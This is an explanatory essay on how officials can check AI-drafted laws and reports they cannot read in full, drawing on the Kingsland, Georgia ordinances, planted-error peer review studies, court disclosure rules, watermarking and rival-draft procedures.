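# How leaders can check AI-drafted work they cannot read in full

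## What the approver signs, and how many errors reviewers miss

Ministers, company executives, judges and city councillors approve long texts that other people wrote. More and more of those texts now come from large language models such as ChatGPT, AI systems that turn a short written instruction into pages of fluent prose. AI-drafted work means a text whose wording came mainly from such a system, whoever edited it afterwards. The approver is the leader who signs the text or votes for it and is then responsible for it. A reviewer checks the text before it reaches the approver. Few approvers have time to read a long text in full, so they usually rely on someone else's checking. Only a few researchers have measured how many errors that checking catches in AI-drafted text, and much of the better evidence comes from medicine and scientific publishing.

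### Kingsland's ordinances

An unusually full public record of the practice comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. In the autumn of 2026, the journalist Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for transcripts of the chatbot sessions used to draft their laws. Some refused, and a few sent screenshots. Kingsland's city manager, Lee Spell, gave him the full history of his free ChatGPT account, which held 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Hsieh described them that November in *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (Transformer, 2026).

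On 23 December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT a set of data center regulations that another Georgia county had considered and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. He had a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026. Before the vote, one member called it really good work and said they didn't know who had put it together. In October 2025, Spell had used ChatGPT to draft an ordinance on water backflow in three minutes. He typed a one-sentence request and then, according to the Uruguayan newspaper El País, said yes to everything ChatGPT offered next: a fuller version, a resolution setting fees, and a guide for staff and customers. Two weeks later, the council approved the package almost verbatim.

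Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, read the backflow ordinance before it reached the council, but when Hsieh later asked him about the $50 inspection fee, he did not recognise the figure. He also said the $25 annual charge for registering each device was an error, because owners should have paid it only once. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, which relays Hsieh's findings, describes faults in the data center ordinance too. The ordinance allowed the largest projects in "Heavy Industrial" zones, a district that Kingsland's code reportedly does not contain. It also let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power that Kingsland normally gives to its planning commission or its council.

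That ordinance was undone by a fault that no reader could have found in its wording. In April Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell that the council had skipped the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Spell told Transformer that the law may not have required one, since the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. On 11 May the council rescinded it 4–0 and put a 365-day moratorium on data center applications.

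So the faults came to light after the votes, when a journalist asked questions and an outside group complained. Spell maintains that "every single ordinance does get human review", which is consistent with the record, since Gaddy's reading was human review. The success rate of such review can't be calculated from the record because nobody counted the mistakes that Spell and his colleagues corrected before a text went to the council.

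No one remembers choosing the $50 fee, though nobody has shown that it is wrong. Spell also could not recall whether he or ChatGPT had set the distance of about 500 feet that another ordinance requires between small homes and existing single-family subdivisions. El País distinguishes delegating the drafting of a law from delegating the decision, and setting a fee or a distance is a decision. A reviewer who looks only for false statements will miss such decisions.

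### From draft to signature

Several people usually work on a long official text. A drafter writes the instruction to the AI system, often with an example text attached, and tidies the result. A reviewer with the relevant expertise, such as a lawyer or an engineer, reads some or all of it. Someone then condenses it into a summary or a decision memo, perhaps also with AI. The approver reads the memo and signs the text.

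The signature covers every page, including those the memo leaves out. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) points out that a lawyer who certifies a filing takes personal responsibility for it, whatever the tool produced, but does not assert that she was right to rely on the tool. A minister's signature on a regulation works in much the same way, making the minister responsible for any errors without showing that anyone looked for them.

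AI drafting shifts more of the work to the reviewer. *Like drinking from a firehose* reports on a panel discussion that Mary Tate and Haibo Yang, of Victoria University of Wellington, held with people from industry. By their account, a person with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often on a subject outside that person's competence, and the expert who reviews it then needs hours to correct it. The drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but they estimate that the drafter now does less than 20%. These figures are impressions from the panel, and nobody measured them. The panel also said that reviewers sometimes "let it go" when the volume gets too great.

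A small organisation may have hardly anyone to review a draft. Spell often does work that would elsewhere go to an in-house lawyer, so for many texts one busy man was both the drafter and the most likely reviewer. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI at the University at Albany, told Transformer that she sees public employees use AI output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions.

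### Two kinds of error, and two ways to catch more of them

An error of commission is something wrong in the text, such as an invented citation or a zoning district that does not exist. An error of omission is something missing that should be there. A reader can catch the first kind by checking the text against a source, as anyone with the Kingsland code could have done with "Heavy Industrial". Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the page shows that a rule is missing.

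In an invented example, a draft regulation has 200 pages and 90,000 words. It contains 1,000 checkable statements (citations, dates, fees, cross-references), and 20 of them are wrong. One careful reviewer finds 12 of the errors. Her detection rate, the share of errors a check finds (called recall in some fields), is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The other eight errors reach the approver. Reading the draft once, at an assumed 238 words a minute, takes about 6.3 hours. If the reviewer also spent three minutes looking up each statement, she would need another 50 hours.

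The approver sees only the 12 corrections, and the reviewer's note would look the same whether the draft had 12 errors or 50. Similarly, a note reporting no errors doesn't show whether the draft had none or the reviewer missed them. Williams notes that when reviewers accept most of an AI tool's output at first sight, the tool may be reliable or the reviewers may be lenient. The example's arithmetic also leaves out errors of omission, since nobody can list the missing statements by checking the ones that are there.

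Detection rate also leaves out false alarms, so one needs to measure precision too, which is the share of a check's warnings that point to real errors. Suppose the reviewer finds her 12 errors but also queries 20 correct statements. Her precision is 12 out of 32, or 38%. Now somebody warns her that a machine wrote the draft and that she should trust nothing in it. She queries more readily and finds 16 errors, but also queries 71 correct statements. A colleague who knows the subject better also finds 16 errors, but queries only 20 correct statements.

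| | Errors found (of 20) | Correct statements queried (of 980) | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, before the warning | 12 | 20 | 60% | 38% |
| Same reviewer, more suspicious | 16 | 71 | 80% | 18% |
| Colleague who discriminates better | 16 | 20 | 80% | 44% |

Judged by detection rate alone, the warning worked exactly as well as the expertise. But the reviewer is no better at telling right statements from wrong ones than she was before; she has only lowered her bar for raising a query. Psychologists separate the two effects with a quantity called d′ (d-prime):

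d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of wrong statements the reviewer queries, F is the share of correct statements she queries, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. Her d′ is 2.3 both before the warning (0.25 + 2.05) and after it (0.84 + 1.46). Her colleague's is 2.9.

The distinction matters in practice because someone must settle all 87 of the suspicious reviewer's queries to fix the same 16 errors that her colleague fixed with 36. A drafter who gets back dozens of groundless queries may well start to dismiss the valid ones too. So a fair test of any check must include correct statements as well as errors, and report the results for both. Williams likewise asks for measurements of how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

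### How much reviewers find unaided

Medical journals have the longest record of counting what reviewers miss. They put known errors (planted errors) into a sound paper, send it out for review, and count how many the reviewers report. In a 1998 trial of this kind by Godlee and colleagues, 221 reviewers sent in reports, commenting on an average of two of the paper's weaknesses. The researchers varied whether reviewers knew the authors' names, and one group did not know it was part of a study. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, with no significant difference, which is some reassurance that reviewers did not behave differently because they were being studied.

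A 2008 study by Schroter and colleagues used a bigger sample. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later paper on the failings of peer review, they put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers of the *British Medical Journal*. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 29 to 33%. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* puts the number of reviewers at 607 and also gives an average of 2.6.

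Reviewers varied widely around that average. On the paper with the lowest score, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, so finding one error and finding four were both ordinary results. An approver who relies on one reader doesn't know which kind of reviewer she has.

These reviewers also spent too long on each paper to have been merely skimming. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of trials, reports that untrained reviewers at the same journal spent an average of 109 minutes per paper and trained ones 117. If a paper ran to about 4,000 words, either time is more than six times what reading it at 238 words a minute would take. Across four trials with 616 reviewers, the pooled result showed no effect of training on the quality of the reviewers' reports, though results varied a good deal between trials.

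The little evidence available suggests that reviewers do no better with authors' real errors than with planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers spotted only a fifth of the actual reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

These findings should partly carry over to a regulation drafted by an AI system. Journal reviewers are experts who read a finished-looking text without a list of things to verify, which is roughly the position of a ministry lawyer with a 200-page draft. But the major errors in the planted-error trials concerned how a study was designed and reported, and spotting those takes judgement. A wrong fee or an invented citation is easier to catch if the reviewer looks it up. A careful reviewer might therefore find more than 30% of an AI draft's errors of commission, and the 60% assumed for the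 hypothetical reviewer allows for this. If she did only as well as the journal's reviewers, she would find about six of the 20 errors and miss 14.

A 2025 study by Biro and colleagues comes closer to a leader's situation, because an AI system wrote the drafts. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, gives the design and figures. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each saw 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits had removed them.

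The 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, so the misses were spread almost evenly, and one unusually difficult message can't explain the result. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for contrary evidence, may well explain the missed errors, but the study can't establish that. All the physicians worked from AI drafts, so there was no second group reviewing the same replies believing a colleague had written them. The peer review results suggest that such a group might have missed about as many errors. The sample was also small, with 20 physicians each reviewing four faulty drafts, for 80 chances to catch an error. And because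 the researchers scored edits, a physician who noticed an error but thought it not worth correcting counts as having missed it.

Practice also differs from the simulation in that a doctor who dislikes a draft can ignore it and type three sentences of her own, whereas nobody at a council or ministry does that with a 200-page document. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In several live systems, clinicians used only 12 to 20% of the drafts at first. The stakes are still real, because in one of the studies, which used GPT-4, about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

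Those results concern AI systems that are now old. A more recent study looked at 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors at a rural health system. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports its finding that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than writing the replies themselves. That finding doesn't show what share of the errors the editing removes. Newer models presumably make fewer errors, but reviewers won't necessarily catch a larger share of them. More than a fifth of the drafts in the simulation were faulty, compared with 2% of the statements in the invented regulation, and a reader who goes 50 statements between errors has less and less reason to stay alert.

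### Review required, effectiveness unmeasured

Courts have gone further than most institutions in putting the duty of review in writing. James Bryan Williams, who works for the appellate division of New York's Supreme Court, read all the AI rules and guidance for the state's courts, including a 2026 model rule that tells people to carefully review the AI-assisted documents they file. He complains that the rules require a judgement, but nobody has supplied the facts needed to make it.

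The rules require a lawyer to understand the tool's limits, verify its output in proportion to the task, and certify that she has reviewed the result. Williams argues that to decide how much verification is enough, she would have to know how often the tool fails at that task, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. He finds scattered evidence on how often tools fail, such as tests in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17 to 33% of queries, but those tests covered particular products that have since changed. He finds no measurements of how likely reviewers are to catch errors in legal work.

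He argues that institutions fill the gap with procedures such as written policies, training, pilot projects and sign-offs. These are easy to audit and can give an illusion of diligence. His best example is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi. A law firm had a written policy requiring its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed documents with invented material. The court ordered the lawyer to attend training courses on AI tools.

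Williams contrasts this with electronic discovery, where software sorts the documents in a lawsuit into relevant and irrelevant. Courts have accepted such software for over a decade because people can measure its performance. The set of documents is fixed, so experts can label a sample and calculate recall and precision. Williams concludes that these statistical methods do not apply to a newly drafted brief or regulation, because it is a single piece of writing.

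Here he seems to give up too early. He most wants to know how often a reviewer catches an AI tool's mistakes. That rate is a property of reviewers, so it can be measured even when every document is different, as the journals did with papers, although no sample can certify that a particular document is free of errors. A court system could plant 20 errors of commission in a few dozen AI-drafted briefs, give them to its own staff, and have a rough detection rate within weeks. It would need to repeat the test as the tools changed, and the result would hold only for the kinds of error it planted.

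His case is strongest for errors of omission, though he overstates it. He writes that the only way to find what's absent is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do, so reviewing the output cannot discharge the duty "even in principle". But his own example is a New York judge who noticed that AI-generated filings tend to ignore controlling decisions of the state's appellate courts. The judge noticed because he already knew what belonged there. A reviewer with that knowledge does catch some omissions without starting over, while someone who learns the subject from the draft has almost no chance. The approver's choice of reviewer therefore matters at least as much as the instruction to review carefully, and the approver can make that choice before drafting begins.

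## Recording which passages an AI wrote

Before drafting begins, the approver can also tell the drafter to record which parts of the text an AI system writes. Such a record could show the reviewer where to look first and could later show whether a person or the AI chose a fee or a distance. The drafter can put a declaration on the document, mark individual passages, or save the AI's first draft along with every later change. The company that runs the AI system can build a watermark into the wording, and anyone can run detection software on the finished text. Human editing makes all of these methods less reliable, though in different ways.

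### What each record can prove

The simplest record is a sentence at the top of the document. Since December 2023, the Federal Court of Canada has required one in any filed document that contains AI-generated content. Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) gives the suggested wording, which goes in the first paragraph: "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document".

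That sentence shows only that the filer admits to using AI, and it reads the same whether ChatGPT wrote the whole submission or a single paragraph. Filers must also work out how much AI help counts. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, suggests that filers ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Checking grammar doesn't count, but asking AI for the leading cases does, even if a lawyer then confirms that every case exists. Under Diner's test, then, human checking never removes the duty to declare. Lawyers still found the boundary unclear in May 2025, when one of them raised it at a meeting with the court's judges.

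Parties before Canada's Trademarks Opposition Board can declare AI use for a whole document or for specific paragraphs, according to Mondaq's *New practice notice for the Trademarks Opposition Board*. Marking specific paragraphs gives a reviewer somewhere to start, but the reviewer still has to trust the drafter, and later edits can make the marks inaccurate. If a lawyer rewrites two of a marked paragraph's four sentences and corrects a date in a third, neither "AI" nor "human" describes the paragraph. If she moves the fourth sentence to another paragraph, the mark may not move with it.

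Software can compare a saved first draft with the final text and show every change, so nobody has to remember what was edited. The chat history shows what the drafter typed. If a $50 fee appears in ChatGPT's output but in no earlier instruction or attached text, ChatGPT proposed it. Lee Spell's saved sessions in Kingsland are such a record, although nobody outside city hall read them until after the council had voted.

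The edit history is the best of these records, but it tracks wording better than it tracks decisions. If an official rewrites an AI system's clause but keeps its 500-foot distance, the history will show her as the author of every word, even though the distance came from the AI. The history also omits anything she did in another program or on a personal account. And a change to one passage doesn't show that she read the others.

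A watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording itself. An AI system writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at most points several tokens would do. In one method, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the system leans towards the favoured half. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens, g, in a text of T tokens and calculate a score:

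z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Text without the watermark scores around zero and exceeds 4 by chance about once in 30,000 passages. If the system picks a favoured token 70% of the time, a 200-token paragraph will contain about 140 of them and score about 5.7, and about 96% of these paragraphs will score above 4. If an editor replaces half the tokens with her own, the average score drops to 2.8, and only about one paragraph in ten still scores above 4. But a 2,000-token chapter that she edits just as heavily scores about 8.9. A watermark can therefore show that a long document contains AI text without showing which paragraphs the AI wrote. It also can't show who chose a fee, because a fee is only a few tokens long.

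Providers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) promise to watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, though according to the code the mark may be less reliable in such text than in very long texts. They must also add digitally signed metadata, a hidden label recording that AI generated the content, to files in formats that support it. Copying the words into a new file usually removes this label. The code also lets providers restrict watermark detection for plain text to verified expert users, so a ministry would need to make sure its reviewers have access.

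Detection software works without help from the drafter or the provider because it analyzes only the wording. Dana Barrett, a commissioner in Fulton County, Georgia, ran a detector on four resolutions before her commission and announced that AI had written them. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that Marvin Arrington Jr., who had introduced three of the four, neither confirmed nor denied using AI and complained that she had called his work "100% AI" without phoning him first. Another commissioner, Ellis, said that he used technology to refine his thoughts and that the county attorney's office reviewed all the work. If he wrote a draft and a chatbot polished it, his account and the detector's result could both be right. Even a correct result doesn't identify mistakes for commissioners to fix.

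AI drafting sometimes leaves a cruder trace. According to iAfrica, reporters in 2025 found "oaicite", a marker many people associate with ChatGPT, attached to web addresses in a US government report on children's health. An editor can delete such a marker in seconds.

### Who has to disclose

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, when AI-generated text is published to inform the public on matters of public interest, whoever used the AI system must disclose that the text is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) notes that the draft Omnibus, that year's package of amendments to the Act, offered extra time only for AI providers' separate duty to make their output detectable.

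According to the European Commission's summary, publishers need not disclose AI text that has gone through human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. This exemption probably covers most regulations and ministerial reports, since officials review them and a minister answers for them. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Commission's draft guidelines require substantive editorial oversight with clear accountability, so text that a person merely "checks" does not qualify. The final guidelines also exempt routine corrections of spelling and grammar, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*.

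Even on the narrow reading, the law allows review in place of disclosure. Given how many errors reviewers missed in the medical studies, review is probably a poor substitute. The duty to disclose also begins at publication, so it doesn't help a minister deciding whether to sign a draft.

New York's court rule on AI, 22 NYCRR Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026 and doesn't require lawyers or parties to disclose AI use when they file. The reason, given in section 161.3 and quoted in Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice*, is that they owe the court the same duties whether or not they use AI. Mondaq's *New York's Part 161* notes that many judges have set their own rules that go further. The state legislature is also considering a bill, A.8546, that would require an affidavit disclosing AI use, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule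 Necessary?*.

Sookman objected on similar grounds when the Canadian court announced its rule. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, he saw no convincing reason to require a declaration when a person had properly verified the content. That objection holds if the verification worked, but a judge who receives the filing can't tell whether it did. The Canadian court wanted declarations so that other people would check again. New York's argument explains who is responsible for a mistake, but not how anyone else would find it.

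Irish government departments mostly restrict AI drafting rather than record which passages an AI wrote. The Irish Times collected ministers' answers to parliamentary questions from Ged Nash, a Labour member, and the rules differ by department. Agriculture does not permit AI for policy documents, speeches, press releases or answers to parliamentary questions. Finance's interim strategy keeps it out of memos for the government. Transport forbids it for parliamentary answers but allows it for first drafts of some official documents. Enterprise also allows it for first drafts and tells staff to be transparent about any significant use. The Children's department was the only one reported to require disclosure whenever AI generates content.

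These answers describe policies, and the ministers gave no figures on whether staff follow them. A ban also makes records less likely, since an official who used a chatbot anyway would be documenting her own breach. Her minister would then be assured that her AI-drafted memo was written without AI. If the department allowed AI drafting and required disclosure, she could at least report her use without admitting to a breach.

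### A handful of declarations

Canada's Federal Court is unusual in having counted the declarations of AI use it receives. In early November 2024, more than ten months after the court's first notice, Justice Diner said it had received two, one in English and one in French. CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports that Chief Justice Paul Crampton put the number for all of 2024 at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record only four or five by the court's last check before the end of May 2025. The same minutes mention an immigration law meeting where more than half of attendees said they used AI.

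The show of hands is weak evidence that lawyers broke the rule, because lawyers can use AI at work without filing its text in court. Detectors offer a better comparison, though the available studies are American. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) drew 200 federal civil complaints at random from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector. They chose Pangram because Imas and Jabarian's comparison of four detectors found that it almost never flagged human text and missed only 0.5% to 3.8% of AI text.

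Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. After that the share rose every year:

| Year of filing | Complaints flagged for AI text |
|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 18.0% |

With only 200 complaints a year, the share for early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 24%. Lawyers, journalists and researchers contribute most of the archive the complaints came from, so people without a lawyer are under-represented. If those people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share is higher. The 800 early complaints are a good test for false alarms, but they can't show how many AI drafts Pangram missed because a lawyer had thoroughly rewritten them.

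In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) scored 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers on three features of the wording. He set the threshold for signs of AI drafting using complaints from before ChatGPT's release. After subtracting the share of those earlier complaints that also crossed the threshold, he estimated that 13.9% of later complaints showed signs of AI drafting. The estimate excludes complaints on standard court forms, where such signs are harder to see.

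If the American rate for 2024 held in Canada, about 980 of the Federal Court's 28,000 filings that year contained AI text (between 500 and 2,000, allowing for the margin of error). Filers declared AI text in at most four. The comparison is rough because most of the Canadian court's cases concern immigration, and a detector may flag some polishing that filers don't have to declare. But even if the Canadian rate were only a tenth of the American one, filers would have declared at most about 4% of the documents with AI text.

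At that level of compliance, a judge learns nothing from a missing declaration. If the American rate applied, 976 of the 27,996 filings without one would contain AI text. That is 3.5%, the same share she would have assumed before checking for a declaration.

Crampton's explanation was that filers were not using AI, did not know about the rule, or were ignoring it. Lawyers have an incentive to ignore it. In May 2024 the court promised not to hold a declaration against the filer, but it wants declarations so that the opposing side will examine the document more closely. Few lawyers would welcome that, and they gain nothing by declaring. They also run little risk of punishment. *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025) describes the court's first personal penalty, which was $100 against an immigration lawyer. The court discovered his undeclared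 use of AI because two of the cases he cited did not exist, so a lawyer who had checked his citations would almost certainly have escaped notice.

A minister is in a stronger position than a court, because the drafters work for her. Her department can provide the AI accounts and save each session automatically, so the record doesn't depend on staff volunteering it. She can also write the requirement into contracts. According to iAfrica, the Canadian government began requiring bidders to disclose all intended uses of AI after Deloitte gave Newfoundland and Labrador an AI-assisted report with false citations. Compliance inside a ministry could therefore be far better than in the Canadian court, as long as staff don't turn to private accounts like the free one Spell used.

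### What a label does for the reviewer

Crampton hoped that a declaration would make the other side check citations and evidence closely, rather than assume that a case exists because a lawyer cited it. He received too few declarations to find out whether it did. In the case with the $100 penalty, the false citations were found first, and they revealed that AI had been used.

A label that increases scrutiny may make a reviewer better at telling wrong statements from right ones, or it may only make her trust all of them less. After her warning, the reviewer of the invented 200-page regulation queried more of everything, and her d′ did not change. A label on a whole document will probably have the same effect, because "AI wrote this" applies equally to the true sentences and the false ones and so doesn't help her tell them apart.

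Distrusting everything an AI wrote also penalises good work. Crampton told Schmitz about early trials in which an AI system and the court's law clerks wrote memos on the same topics, and judges tried to identify which memos were the AI's. In almost a quarter of cases, the judges thought the AI memo was better. A judge who marked down every memo labelled as AI-written would have marked those down too.

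Knowing that AI wrote a text doesn't guarantee careful reading either. The physicians in the 2025 simulation worked with AI-generated replies throughout and still missed most of the faulty ones, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether knowing helped or harmed. A proper test would give two groups of reviewers the same text, labelled for only one group, and compare their d′. If the label only made reviewers query more of everything, the department could get the same effect by telling staff to be suspicious.

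The case for marking AI-written passages is stronger if the marks guide what reviewers check rather than how they feel about the text. Looking up all 1,000 statements in the regulation would take 50 hours. Suppose the reviewer has only 20 hours, enough for 400 statements, and that the AI wrote 400 of the statements, which contain 16 of the 20 errors. If she picks 400 statements at random, she can expect to come across eight errors. If she checks the marked passages instead, she will come across all 16 errors in them, without being any better at judging a statement.

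How much the marks help depends on where the errors are. If the errors are spread evenly through the text, the marked passages contain eight and the marks don't help her. They also don't help when AI wrote the whole document, as it nearly did with Kingsland's backflow ordinance. Then she needs something more specific, such as marks on the passages most likely to be wrong.

It isn't known how strongly errors cluster in the AI-written parts of official documents. The public scandals give only error rates for whole documents. iAfrica reports that at least six of the 67 sources in South Africa's draft AI policy did not exist, and that 26 of the 492 footnotes in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency were incorrect. Those documents became known because they were bad, so their error rates may not be typical. A department that saves its drafts could measure the clustering in its own documents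 by recording whether the AI or a person wrote each sentence in which a reviewer corrects an error.

Marking the passages an AI wrote helps a reviewer choose how to check them. Inventing sources is a typical fault of AI systems and presumably rare among officials, so it is worth checking every citation in a marked passage. There may be many, since Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting contained markedly more citations than the others. Courts dismissed 61.1% of these complaints, compared with 53.6% of the rest. If a marked passage sets a fee or a distance, the reviewer needs the saved draft to find out whether an official chose the number. If none did, someone should choose it before the approver signs.

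## Commissioning rival drafts, devil's advocates and red teams

An official who finds an unexplained $50 inspection fee in a draft may ask whether $50 is the right amount. She is less likely to ask whether the city should charge a fee at all, because the draft already includes one. Drafting settles many such questions before anyone starts editing, including who gets which powers and what the rule leaves out. An approver who wants alternatives can commission a second draft, appoint someone to argue against the first one, or have a team attack it.

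### How a first draft limits its editors

In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that American regulators breach their duty to give reasons if they let an AI system write those reasons, even if they edit the result. Writing is partly a test of whether a decision makes sense. Judges sometimes find that a view of a case "won't write", because its problems appear when they try to put it on paper. People who only edit a draft skip that test, and Dooling thinks that busy editors are too easily tempted to accept its framing.

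People seem to edit AI text lightly. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions and wrote out their reasoning. They then received an AI-generated paragraph to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. Some presumably left it alone because it was already right. But they had an easier task than a minister, who may have 200 pages to check on a subject she barely knows, because they had only one paragraph to fix and had just written down their own views.

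*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers made smaller edits to AI-generated abstracts than to human-written ones. The average difference was about 63 characters, or roughly ten words. The AI abstracts may simply have needed less work.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI assistant shift from coming up with ideas themselves to evaluating and elaborating the AI's. An editor working from an AI draft may make the same shift. She can then still catch mistakes in what the draft says, but she is badly placed to notice what it leaves out.

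### Multiple advocacy

Government departments quarrel over policy whether or not their leader wants them to. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed turning those quarrels into a balanced debate. Under his system, called multiple advocacy, officials argue for competing options and the leader chooses between them.

To make this work, the leader must make sure somebody argues for each option worth considering, and bring in outsiders if nobody inside will do it. She must make up for differences in resources, so that an office with two analysts can compete with one that has 200. She must also watch for faults in the process, such as advisers settling the matter among themselves beforehand, and correct them before they affect her choice.

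Few leaders have time to run this process themselves, so someone else has to. In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, a thesis on the Carter presidency, Moens gives this job to the national security adviser. A custodian can hardly run a fair debate if she favours one option. She also needs enough standing to make a powerful department share its information.

*Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), which reviewed three decades of research, found that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors but had been used unevenly, which makes them hard to evaluate. Successes may also be over-represented, because a debate that exposed a blunder is probably easier to find in the archives than one that wasted time.

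Preparing several options used to take a lot of staff time. If an AI tool can produce 50 pages in 15 to 30 minutes, as the panel at Victoria University of Wellington estimated, a second 200-page draft would take an hour or two, so even a city the size of Kingsland could commission one.

### A procedure for rival drafts

A second draft is most useful if it doesn't grow out of the first. One way to organise the work is this:

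1. The approver, or someone acting for her, writes a one-page brief with the purpose of the text, the legal limits and the questions it must settle. The brief includes no model text. A second person checks it, because both drafters will repeat any mistake in it.
2. Two drafters work from different sources. One might start from the existing city code and the other from the state statute and other cities' ordinances.
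3. Neither drafter sees the other's text, notes or chat sessions. They send questions about the brief in writing, and if a question exposes a flaw in it, both get the answer.
4. A third person compares the drafts and lists only the disagreements. These include different fees, dates, citations and powers, and anything that appears in one draft but not in the other.
5. A reviewer looks up the factual disagreements, and the approver decides the rest.

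Ordinary comparison software doesn't help with the fourth step, because two texts written separately differ in almost every sentence. Someone has to compare the drafts topic by topic, perhaps with an AI system's help, and may overlook some disagreements. For a very long text, it may make sense to commission a rival version of only the parts where a mistake could do the most damage.

Comparing rival drafts gives the approver a list of decisions to make. In Kingsland, a second draft of the backflow ordinance with a different inspection fee, or none, would have put the fee on the council's list. The comparison also helps catch omissions, because a rule that appears in only one draft goes on the list.

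Dooling's objection would still apply if AI systems wrote both drafts, since neither would contain the officials' own reasons. The procedure partly answers her objection, because officials have to think about every point on which the drafts differ, though they can still avoid thinking wherever the drafts agree.

### How shared errors stay hidden

A comparison can't expose a mistake that both drafts make in the same way, so its value depends on how often that happens. Suppose each draft gets 2% of the invented regulation's 1,000 checkable statements wrong. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one draft makes a mistake at the same point in the other no more likely, both drafts will be wrong on an average of 0.4 statements (0.02 × 0.02 × 1,000). The comparison then exposes nearly every error.

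Correlated errors coincide more often than chance would produce. The share of statements on which both drafts are wrong is then:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the error rate of each draft and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the drafts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the drafts are always wrong about the same statements. With p = 0.02 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.0004 + 0.0098, or 1.02%. The drafts now share about ten wrong statements.

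| Correlation of errors | Statements wrong in both drafts | First draft's errors exposed (of 20) | Disagreements to look up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 19.6 | 39 |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 15.7 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 16.1 | 3.9 | 8 |

These figures assume that both drafts cover the same 1,000 statements, that they make the same error whenever both are wrong on a point, and that the reviewer settles every disagreement correctly. Real lists of disagreements will be longer, because separate drafters also make different choices that are not errors.

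Even so, a rival draft seems worthwhile at a correlation of 0.5. If each lookup takes three minutes, the reviewer can check 20 disagreements in an hour and find half the errors in the first draft. Checking all 1,000 statements would take her 50 hours. Comparing the drafts also takes time, but probably much less than checking every statement.

An approver may wrongly treat agreement between the drafts as proof. At a correlation of 0.5, the drafts agree on about 980 statements, and ten of those are wrong. The error rate among the agreed statements is therefore about 1%, only half the original 2%.

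### People who work separately make the same mistakes

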